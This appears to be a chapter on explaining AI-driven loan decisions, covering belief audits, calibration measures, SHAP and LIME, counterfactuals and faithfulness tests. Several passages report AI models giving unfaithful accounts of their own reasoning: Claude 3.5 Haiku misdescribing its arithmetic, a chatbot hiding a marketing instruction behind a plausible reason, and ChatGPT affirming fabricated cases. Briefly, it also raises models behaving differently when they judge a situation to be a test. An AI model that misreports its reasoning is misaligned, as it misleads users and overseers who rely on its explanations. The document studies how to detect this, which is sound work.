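The lender can't tell whether users have become more or less careful by comparing false trust between two chatbots of different accuracy, or for one chatbot before and after an upgrade. But false trust does measure something users would care about, which is how often they are wrong when they believe the chatbot.

Overreliance and false trust can move in opposite directions. Palod and colleagues showed people AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Overreliance was 58% among people who also saw an argument for the answer and 54% among those who saw only the answer. But false trust was lower among people who saw the argument, at 44% compared with 47%, because they also accepted many more of the right answers.

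Reducing overreliance shouldn't be the only goal either. The users in the table's first column judge 77 answers correctly: they accept 72 right ones and reject 5 wrong ones. Believing everything would have raised their overreliance to 100%, but they would have judged 80 answers correctly, because they rejected 8 right answers and only 5 wrong ones. When half the answers are wrong, the same doubts help, giving 57.5 correct judgements instead of the 50 they would get by believing everything. Which error the lender should worry about more depends on how much harm each does. An applicant who believes a false reason may lose 16 months, whereas one who doubts a true reason may lose only the time it takes to phone the lender.

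### Measuring misplaced confidence

Two people can both accept an answer, or both reject it, with very different degrees of confidence, so researchers also ask for the probability that the answer is right. The simplest measure of overconfidence subtracts accuracy from average confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this measure to the models themselves, which were 88% confident on average and 79% accurate, or 9 points overconfident.

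An average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose 80 of the chatbot's 100 answers are right. Users give 60 of the answers a 90% chance of being right and the other 40 a 60% chance, and in each group 80% turn out to be right. Their average confidence is 78%, almost exactly the true figure. But they were 10 points too confident about the first group and 20 points too doubtful about the second. Expected calibration error, or ECE, counts both mistakes. It sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the size of the error, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

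ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in group − accuracy in group|

Here that gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. Perfect calibration would give 0.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a user was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The users in the example score exactly 0.5, because the answers they were more confident about were no more often right. Their average confidence alone would not show this.

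Steyvers and colleagues used both measures to compare people's beliefs about a language model's answers with the model's confidence, the researchers' term for the probability it assigns to an answer. Users normally don't see this probability. The calibration gap is the users' ECE minus the model's, and the discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus the users'.

Each participant judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini had answered trivia questions. One group of 122 people saw the models' default explanations, and the other 179 saw versions altered in wording and length. The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the wording had always matched the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when the model gave its answer a low probability.

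| | ECE: model | ECE: users, default wording | ECE: users, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: users, default wording | AUC: users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. On the exam questions, people mostly erred by being too confident. Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o-mini that gap was already small, and users ended up slightly better calibrated than the model. The discrimination gap shrank by 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM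 2 and 51% for GPT-4o-mini.

These improvements come with two qualifications. First, nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording followed its confidence. The researchers kept the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, discarded the rest, and chose the cut-offs between "sure" and "not sure" that worked best on the same data. Less favourable cut-offs gave smaller gains, though for GPT-3.5 the average over all of them still beat the default explanations. Second, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. They followed the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right less often than the model. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. Likewise, an applicant who learns that the chatbot is unsure why the lender refused her will still need to ask someone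 else.

The size of the gaps may not carry over to everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-4o-mini got 63% right in the experiment but 85% in a larger sample of trivia questions. The models are also several generations old, and there seems to be no direct replication with current ones. Newer studies test only the models, not their users. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), the stated confidence of all eight models tested on one benchmark exceeded their accuracy, by about 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and nearly 60 for the worst model. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews attempts to separate right from wrong factual answers by a model's confidence and finds AUC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Users who have only that confidence to go on can't do better than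 this, however well the chatbot words it. The lender would have to test its own chatbot to find out how far current users fall short of it.

### How to run a belief audit

A belief audit is a small study that compares what users believe about a system with what is true of it. The lender should first write down the facts about the system, because it needs them to tell which beliefs are false. In the refused applicant's case, the lender would run the scoring model again with one detail about her changed and see whether the decision changes.

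**Whom to recruit.** Participants should be people who will use the system or be affected by it. Here, that means loan officers, approved applicants and refused applicants, with enough people in each group to report its results separately. Colleagues from the software team are poor substitutes. In Ehsan and Riedl's robot study, people with a background in AI misread the numbers for different reasons than everyone else. Li and Aral found that people with a college degree or experience in the technology industry trusted AI search results more than others did, while reference links raised trust more among people with less education.

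Participants should also find it as hard to check the answers as real users do. Palod and colleagues recruited people who had finished high school and gave them engineering college entrance exam problems that they could follow but mostly couldn't solve. Before each problem, the researchers asked participants whether they knew the answer, might work it out or couldn't solve it, so they could analyse these cases separately. The lender can similarly ask applicants whether they have ever worked in lending.

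**What to show participants.** Participants need to see real replies, including enough wrong ones to measure overreliance. If the chatbot is right 98% of the time, a random sample of 100 replies will contain only about two errors. Palod and colleagues made half of their answers wrong for this reason. The lender can do the same and then put its chatbot's real accuracy into the formula for false trust. This assumes that people would treat each reply the same way if errors were rarer. If 50 applicants each judge four wrong replies, an overreliance rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, assuming the judgements are independent. The true margin is somewhat larger because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

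The replies should concern invented applicants, because someone who sees a false reason for why the lender refused her may act on it. At the end, the lender should tell everyone which replies were wrong, as Jones and colleagues did by giving participants the correct answer to every question.

It is better to ask users for a prediction that can turn out wrong than to ask "Do you understand why the lender refused this person?", which mostly measures the illusion of understanding. An open question, such as "What did this reply tell you?", should come first, before more specific questions put ideas into people's heads.

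| Belief | Question | How the lender checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How reliable the score is | Of 100 self-employed customers with a score of 15%, how many will fail to repay? | Repayment records for self-employed customers |
| What it is for | The lender has approved this person for $12,000. What does that tell you about whether she can afford it? | The developer's description of what the model predicts |
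| Why it gave this output | If she had been in her job for two years and nothing else had changed, would the lender have approved her? | A second run of the scoring model |
| Whose interests it serves | How did the chatbot choose the loan it recommended? | The instructions the lender gave the chatbot |

The reliability question uses 15% rather than 31% because the lender has no repayment records for people it refused. The question about interests is about how the chatbot made its choice, because users find it hard to infer motives from behaviour. Jones and colleagues instructed some advisors to argue for the wrong answer every time. Students who learned the correct answer after each discussion noticed that such an advisor was usually wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

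The lender also needs to know which beliefs its chatbot caused and which ones people already held. It can ask participants the same question before and after they see the reply, as Vafa and colleagues did, or show the reply to only half of them and compare the two groups' answers. Asking twice needs fewer people but may itself prompt some of them to change their answer.

**Why to record decisions.** Ratings of trust are easy to collect, but they can be a poor guide to what people do. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, students didn't find out whether their advisor had been right. Some had an advisor that was right in the first four discussions, and others had one that was wrong in all four. In the fifth discussion, the first group switched to the advisor's answer 90% of the time and the second group 89%. In a survey afterwards, though, the second group said that their advisor had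 been wrong more often. From the survey alone, researchers would have had reason to think that these students were on their guard.

The researchers got a similar result when the fifth question was one that students had answered correctly and very confidently. Without feedback, an advisor with a perfect record talked 38% of students out of the right answer, and one that had always been wrong talked 48% out of it, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 67% and 21%. Loan applicants rarely get such feedback. The refused applicant won't discover for 16 months that her job was not the problem, so the lender can't count on her learning this from experience. For the same reason, the audit should not reveal correct answers until the end.

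Participants should therefore accept or reject each reply and say what they would do next, such as wait, ask for less or complain. A small payment for each correct judgement, such as the 25 cents Palod and colleagues paid, gives them a reason to think about their answers.

Suppose 60 people who have been refused loans all read the invented applicant's file and the refusal. Half also read the chatbot's reply about her eight months in the job. Among these 30 people, 21 predict that the lender would have approved her after two years in the job, and 18 say that in her place they would wait. Among the 30 who saw no reply, 9 make the same prediction and 6 would wait. The second run of the scoring model shows that she would still have been refused. Some people evidently already believe that time in a job decides loans, but the reply more than doubles their number, and most of those who believe it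 would act on it.

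## Choosing an explanation of how an input became an output

If the audit confirms that the chatbot's replies mislead applicants, the lender has to decide what to tell them instead. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want to know which facts counted against her, what would have changed the decision, how the lender treated people like her, or what rule it followed. These questions need different kinds of explanation, and a correct answer to one can mislead an applicant who was asking another.

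### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each fact about an applicant, called a feature, a number for how far it raised or lowered her score. Two programs for this, LIME and SHAP, are especially common. LIME makes many altered copies of an application, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's numbers are the attributions. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It treats the features as the players and divides the difference between the applicant's score and a comparison score among them.

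With two features, the arithmetic can be done by hand. A simpler system than the lender's might score applicants on income and missed payments, and approve anyone with at least 45 points. A typical applicant scores 60. Low income alone lowers the score to 50, as do missed payments alone. An applicant with both problems scores only 20, because the system penalizes the combination much more than either problem alone. The 40-point gap between her score and the typical applicant's can be divided between the two features by starting with the typical applicant and switching to her features one at a time, in both possible orders.

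| Order | Effect of low income | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 to 50: −10 | 50 to 20: −30 |
| Missed payments first | 50 to 20: −30 | 60 to 50: −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −20 | −20 |

For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score of someone with the applicant's values for the features in S and the comparison's values for the rest. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so programs often estimate the result from a sample of orders.

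Suppose the applicant reads that her missed payments lowered her score by 20 points. She works out that clearing them would bring her to 40, still below the pass mark of 45, and gives up. In fact she would score 50 and pass. The −20 is an average of −10 and −30, and only the −30 applies to someone whose income is already low.

Attribution explains a score, but applicants usually care about the decision, and the feature with the largest attribution can have no effect on the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) describes a system that acts whenever a score reaches 1. Two features add 1 point each, and a third adds 10 points for each of the first two that is present. With all three present, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. But the third feature never changes the decision, because it adds points only when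 at least one of the others is present, and either of those is enough to bring the score to 1.

### Whom the figures compare the applicant with

The explanation can instead compare the same applicant with someone who also has a low income but has never missed a payment, and who therefore scores 50. Income gets 0, because the two applicants don't differ in it, and missed payments get the whole −30. This time she can add the 30 points back to her 20 and correctly conclude that she would pass.

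Both sets of figures are correct. The first explains why she scored lower than a typical applicant, and the second explains why she scored lower than someone on a similar income who pays on time. If the lender prints the figures without stating the comparison, she has to guess which one it used. She may well guess wrong, because the usual comparison is the average score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no possible applicant with that score, so it may not be what anyone expected.

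The choice of comparison group also matters with real loan data. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, trained a model on data from the loan company Lending Club and examined its rejection of a high-income borrower with a predicted default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, the borrower's credit score and income each got an attribution of 0.00, as if they had played no part. Compared with accepted applicants only, each got 0.02, and the attribution for the debt-to-income ratio rose from 0.00 to 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons.

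The main reason given for a refusal can change with the comparison group, even when the applicant's record and the model stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with two groups of 50 applicants who had only just passed. They drew the first group at random and filled the second with the 50 whom the model's trees treated most like the refused applicant. The leading reason differed between the two comparisons for 32% of refusals. In one pronounced case, an applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. Late payments were by far the largest factor in the first comparison, but card borrowing was the largest in the second, because everyone in the second group had also paid late.

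American credit rules don't settle which comparison a lender should use. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes official guidance that suggests comparing a refused applicant either with people at or slightly above the pass mark or with all applicants. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the comparison deliberately and stating it in the question, as in "Why did this application score 0.28 when the accepted ones scored lower?" The lender should likewise choose its comparison deliberately and state it in its replies to applicants.

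### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. To find one, software alters features and reruns the model, searching for a small change that reverses the result. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that no part of the change should be enough by itself to reverse the decision. The points example has two such explanations: the applicant would have passed without the missed payments, and she would have passed with a typical income. Either explanation would have kept her from giving up.

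The lender could rerun the model with smaller loans for the applicant whom the chatbot misled about her job. Suppose her risk falls below the 20% limit at $8,000. The chatbot could then tell her, "If you had asked for $8,000 over four years, we would have approved you." She could act on that today instead of waiting 16 months.

There are usually several counterfactuals to choose from. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found three for one loan refusal: an above-average loan amount, a below-average income and a below-average credit score. Changing any one of these to the average would have reversed the decision. Their method lets the lender set a penalty for each change, so that the search starts with things people can alter. A man warned about his heart, for example, gains little from learning that the system would not have warned a woman. But firms could also abuse the freedom to choose. In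 *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) imagine a market in which companies bid to advertise beside explanations, and warn that firms might add unnecessary features to an explanation to make it worth more.

A counterfactual holds only if everything else stays the same and the lender keeps using the same model, but readers easily mistake it for a promise of approval. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have been enough and finds a better-paid job. Changing jobs resets the length of employment, which the model also uses, so the second application may fail too.

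Readers may also think that the feature causes the outcome in the real world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. Others also read explanations, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. People who read these explanations were more willing to recommend the actions they implied, such as buying a plant, whereas the prediction alone made no significant difference. In a second experiment, the effect was weaker when people read a note that AI systems capture correlations, which are not necessarily causal. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which helped make such explanations popular,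 had already stressed that they describe only the system's "beliefs", which need not match reality.

### Similar cases and rules

An applicant who suspects unfair treatment may care more about how the lender treated other people. Software can search past applications for the ones most similar to hers and show what happened to them. The matches depend on how similarity is measured. For a model made of decision trees, Sudjianto and Burakov used one such measure, the share of trees in which two applicants end up on the same path. This finds people whom the model treats alike, but the applicant may not see them as similar to her.

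Showing a refused loan applicant three similar people who were also refused can make the refusal look inevitable. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that people without expert knowledge tend to ignore sample size and to treat examples that come easily to mind as more typical than they are. The lender should therefore say how it chose the cases and how many others it could have shown. It also has to disguise the cases, because they contain details of other customers' finances.

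A rule covers many cases at once. Some programs, such as Anchors, look for a short condition under which the model almost always gives the same output, whatever the other features are. For the lender, the rule might be "The model refuses 97% of applications to borrow more than a third of yearly income for more than three years." A loan officer can use this to predict when the model will refuse. But officers may forget the other 3%, and they may believe that the model contains this rule, when the program has only summarised several hundred trees. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that small changes to the input can make Anchors produce a different rule.

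### Cited sources and rationales

Chatbots commonly support their answers with links or reasons. Links usually come from a search, in which the software finds documents related to the question and adds passages from them to the text that the language model continues. A link shows readers where they can check an answer, but they may assume that somebody has already checked it. Even random links raised trust when Ding and colleagues attached them to answers.

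A rationale is an explanation in ordinary language that a language model writes for its own answer. Many chatbots also generate long working notes before they answer and display a summary of them. Users can mistake either text for a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the model produces a rationale like any other output, by predicting likely words without examining its own calculation. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was.

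A link can show that a statement is correct, but not why the model made it. Sarkar is therefore too generous in counting links as true explanations on the grounds that they rest on an authority outside the model. Sarkar's objection to rationales, however, is weaker for notes that the model writes before its answer, because each word of the notes becomes part of the input for the words that follow and so can affect the answer. The notes may still omit what mattered most, and a summary of them leaves out more, so their accuracy needs testing. Sarkar would have a chatbot introduce any rationale with a disclaimer, such as "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour", and then offer arguments for and against its answer, which users could weigh on their merits.

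The lender's chatbot has a harder task, because it is explaining another model's decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave their language models the three largest Shapley values, the applicant's details alongside figures for accepted applicants, the predicted risk, and the threshold. A reply based on this material is a feature attribution in ordinary language, plus any mistakes the language model makes. Like the Shapley values, the reply depends on a comparison, so the lender should make sure that the figures for other applicants come from the same group used to calculate those values. Otherwise, the reply will mix two comparisons.

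### Why methods disagree about the same decision

A lender that uses several methods to explain one loan refusal will probably get different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations of the same prediction conflict. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. The methods often disagreed, and they disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features each, than on criminal records with seven. But LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the parts of images in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90.

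Pratama and Tseng compared how LIME and SHAP ranked the features of their credit model across many applicants. Eight features appeared in both top tens, but in different orders. Owning a home ranked first in LIME and eleventh in SHAP.

The programs may answer different questions, as the two comparisons in the points example did. They also differ in how they simulate a missing fact. Merrick and Taly describe a removal firm whose model recommends every man and no women, regardless of how much they can lift. In the firm's data, all the good lifters happen to be men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as originally defined gives equal credit to his sex and his lifting, because his lifting predicts the recommendation as well as his sex does. This result would hide the discrimination from an auditor. KernelSHAP, a common version of the program, fills in missing facts without regard to the known ones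 and gives all the credit to his sex.

Shapley values are popular partly because a theorem shows that only they satisfy certain reasonable conditions. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that this uniqueness means little in practice, because Shapley values can be applied to a model in many ways that give very different results.

Explanations can also vary by chance. Merrick and Taly explained a forecast of 210 bicycle rentals using 100 randomly chosen comparisons. The hour of the day received an attribution of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15, so it was uncertain whether the hour raised or lowered the forecast. Data preparation can change an explanation too. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that sorting ages into bands, without changing the model, produced large changes in SHAP attributions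 in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, although the predicted class stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeats of the same run.

Disagreement between programs is one of seven failures in Bove and colleagues' typology. The first four come from the system and the last three from how people receive an explanation. The examples here apply them to the lender:

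- Misleading: the model's prediction is wrong, or the explanation doesn't match the model. The reply about eight months in the job is an explanation of this kind.
- Competing: parts of one explanation conflict. The chatbot lists a high income as a point against the applicant and a low debt as a point in her favour, although she sees both as good signs.
- Unstable: two nearly identical applicants get different reasons.
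- Incompatible: LIME and SHAP name different main reasons.
- Mismatched: the applicant wants to know what to change and gets a bar chart.
- Counterintuitive: a loan officer with 20 years' experience rejects a true explanation because it contradicts what she knows.
- Biased inference: the applicant reads only the first reason and forms her opinion from that.

Bove and colleagues recommend first checking that an explanation matches the model, since developers can do that without users. They also warn that failures combine. If someone misreads −20 as the gain from clearing her missed payments, the explanation's format has contributed to her mistake.

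Data scientists have no settled way to resolve disagreements between explanation methods. In 86% of responses to Krishna and colleagues' online study, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Bove and colleagues describe three options: hiding the disagreement, showing it or combining the methods. Hiding the disagreement lets the lender pick whichever reason suits its interests. Averaging the scores is little better, because in the points example it would give missed payments −25, which is correct for neither comparison. Pratama and Tseng suggest that when methods agree on the main features but not on their order, combining the lists is more defensible than averaging the scores.

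Loan officers can use more detail than applicants can. *XALIGN* (2026) describes a display for credit data that shows where three explanation methods (rules, SHAP and LIME) agree. The methods agreed about having no current account, low savings, and the length and size of the loan, but only partly about age. Officers could rely more on the reasons that all three methods support, though the methods can share a mistake.

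Applicants shouldn't have to choose between explanations from different programs. The lender should first decide what question the explanation needs to answer, then use a method that answers it, and rerun the model to confirm any claim about what would have changed the decision. If the order of the reasons is uncertain, the notice can list them unranked and add: "We found these reasons by comparing you with applicants we approved. Another comparison could give different reasons."

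### Using a model that people can read

Four scores (60, 50, 50 and 20) and the pass mark completely describe the points system in the worked example, so explaining it doesn't require Shapley values. An applicant who saw the scores and the pass mark would know at once that clearing her missed payments was enough to pass.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model. If it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere, and the reader can't tell where. Rudin also denied that opaque models are generally more accurate on tables of meaningful facts, such as credit records. One well-known understandable model predicts whether a defendant will be arrested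 again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret.

Rudin's first argument is strongest against LIME and extracted rules, which are approximations. A counterfactual that the lender has confirmed on the model is exactly true of that case, and the Shapley values in the worked example contained no error. People misread both, however, which is also a reason to prefer a model they can inspect in full.

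Whether the claim about accuracy holds depends on the data. Pratama and Tseng's complex model wrongly flagged far fewer good borrowers than logistic regression did, and a lender can't ignore that. But other readable models, such as those that fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the results, can capture patterns that logistic regression misses. The lender should build the best readable model it can and compare its accuracy with the complex model's on the lender's own applicants. If the difference is small, the opaque model is hard to justify, because every explanation of it adds ways to mislead people.

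Readable models also have limits. A decision tree is easy to follow only while it is small. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that a readable model can't always replace a system that combines several models. For some tasks, such as holding a conversation, nobody knows how to build a model that people can read from end to end. The lender could still give reasons for a refusal without using a language model. A readable scoring model could supply the reasons, fixed sentences could present them, and the chatbot could just answer questions about opening hours.

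### Matching the explanation to the question

| The user's question | Kind of explanation | Caveat to print beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts counted most against me? | Feature attribution | These figures compare you with applicants we approved. You can't add them up to predict a new score. |
| What would have changed the decision? | Counterfactual explanation | This assumes that nothing else changes and that we still use the same model. Other changes might also work. |
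| How did you treat people like me? | Similar past cases | We chose these cases because the model treated them like yours. They may not be typical. |
| When does the system usually decide this way? | Extracted rule | This is a summary of the model and has exceptions. |
| How exactly did you work out my score? | Readable model | This is the whole calculation. It doesn't show what causes people to miss repayments. |
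| Where can I check this statement? | Cited source | The chatbot may have misread this source. Open it before you rely on the answer. |
| What are the arguments for this answer? | Rationale or reasoning summary | An AI wrote these reasons. They may not be how it reached the answer. |

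## Checking that an explanation is true of the system

The chatbot's reply about the refused applicant's eight months in the job was plausible but not faithful. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader, and faithful to the degree that it names what actually drove the output. If the scoring model had raised her risk because she applied at three in the morning, a reply that told her so would be faithful even if she thought it absurd. The compliance officer who read the sample replies could judge only their plausibility, because nothing in a reply shows which facts the scoring model used.

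A language model can be just as wrong about how it did its own work, even a simple sum. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the model worked like a lookup table, with something like an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and other parts did some calculation. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That method also gives 95, so a reader has no reason to doubt the description.

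Barez and colleagues set three main conditions for a faithful explanation. The reasons it gives must make a difference to the output, the output must depend on those reasons and not on something hidden, and the explanation must include every critical factor. The reply about the applicant's job fails all three, while the housing refusal that cited a family's assets but omitted the home they owned fails only the last. Barez and colleagues also ask for sound reasoning, but they treat this as less strict because an accurate account of a model's bad reasoning would also be unsound.

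Before testing an explanation, the lender has to decide which system it is about. A customer who asks the chatbot "Why did you refuse me?" is asking about the scoring model, while "Why do you recommend this secured loan?" is a question about the chatbot itself.

### The counterfactual test

Anyone with access to the scoring model can change an application and see what happens to the score. A counterfactual test of the reply about the applicant's job goes like this:

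1. Write down what the explanation implies. If eight months in the job was the reason, a longer time in the job should lower her risk substantially.
2. Choose a realistic change, such as two years. Forty years would be a poor choice for a woman of 30, because the model has never seen such an applicant and its output could be meaningless.
3. Change that one fact and leave the rest of the application alone.
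4. Run the model on both versions and compare the results with the prediction.
5. Repeat the test with facts that the explanation left out.

Suppose two years in the job lowers her risk from 31% to 30%, while asking for $8,000 instead of $12,000 lowers it to 19%. Then the chatbot was wrong to cite her time in the job, and it omitted the actual reason, which was the amount she requested.

The lender should look at the score as well as the decision. In the housing example, either the assets or the home was enough for a refusal, so removing only one doesn't change the decision. A tester who changed one fact at a time and looked only at the decision would conclude that neither mattered. Changing facts in pairs avoids this mistake. Language models have similar redundancy. Barez and colleagues describe a model that worked out the square root of 144 by noting that 12 × 12 = 144. When researchers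 deleted that step, the model still answered 12, perhaps because it had also memorised the answer. A change in the output is therefore good evidence that a factor mattered, but an unchanged output is weaker evidence that it didn't.

The scoring model always gives the same application the same score, but a chatbot's replies vary, so the tester has to run each version many times and compare how often each result occurs. Suppose the applicant asks why the chatbot recommended the secured loan, and it answers that the loan suits her circumstances. The lender deletes the marketing team's instruction and repeats the conversation 30 times. If the chatbot recommends the loan in 28 of 30 runs with the instruction and 3 of 30 without it, the instruction caused the recommendation, and the answer about her circumstances was unfaithful. Thirty runs are enough to detect an effect that large but not a small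 one, because a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### Finding the real cause

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. Their software collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator picks something unexpected in the responses and tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. A second AI then reviews how well the results support the investigator's conclusion.

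In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) produces whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs, for example as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, which doesn't change what the function does, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. It had apparently relied on the names max and min instead of the arithmetic.

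The investigator's other edits show how much work it takes to establish even a simple cause:

| Change to the prompt | Runs with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename max only | 17% |
| Rename min only | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

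The rest of the script clearly didn't cause the error, which was just as common without it. The two names caused the most errors when they appeared together, and other names that suggest limits also caused errors. The investigator also rejected the idea that the model had deliberately not mentioned a bug in order to be helpful. That conclusion looks too strong, because asking the model about bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the investigator's written conclusions to be partly wrong and treat only the measured changes as ground truth.

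Another case shows why a tester should change things that nobody would think of as reasons. The researchers' prompt asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Given this prompt, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its working notes gave the show's fame as the reason. But the model chose the show in 30 of 30 runs when it was at the top of the list and only 4 of 30 when it was at the bottom, although the show was equally famous in both positions. The lender's chatbot might likewise mention an applicant's job because it comes first in the file that the software pastes in, so the lender should try changing the order of the details in the file.

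A full investigation cost about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, and cheaper models completed investigations successfully for less than a tenth of that. Rerunning the lender's own scoring model costs almost nothing, so the lender could check every reason before the chatbot sends it.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether looking inside a model could reveal the causes of its behaviour without making any edits. They gave an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone, for either of the two target models or for predictors from any of the three companies. The tools' output usually described both the edited detail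 and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

Similar tools have helped researchers find quirks that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so the result doesn't show that such tools are useless. The predictors could also only read the models' internal activity, not alter it. A lender can learn more, with less effort, by editing the input. The result is more worrying for questions that no clean edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it classified the situation as a test.

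### Measuring how much an explanation helps prediction

Counterfactual tests can check individual explanations. To rate a model's explanations in general, researchers often measure simulatability, which is how well someone can predict the model's behaviour given its explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase version. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, and guesses how the model will answer the altered one. The predictor then guesses again after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. Since the explanation is the only new information, any improvement should come from it.

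A given improvement means more when there was little room for one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the improvement by the largest possible one. They call the result normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it. The explanation closed 9 of the 30 percentage points between 70% and perfect prediction, so NSG is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.30. A rise from 90% to 93% gives the same figure. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanation, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it made predictions worse.

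Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made and explained yes-or-no judgements about cases described in a few lines, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. For the altered questions, the researchers used real cases from the same data that differed from the originals in at most two details, which gave 7,000 pairs. Five other language models acted as predictors. Every model's explanations improved their predictions, with an average NSG between 11% and 37% and a gain in plain accuracy of 4 to 11 percentage points.

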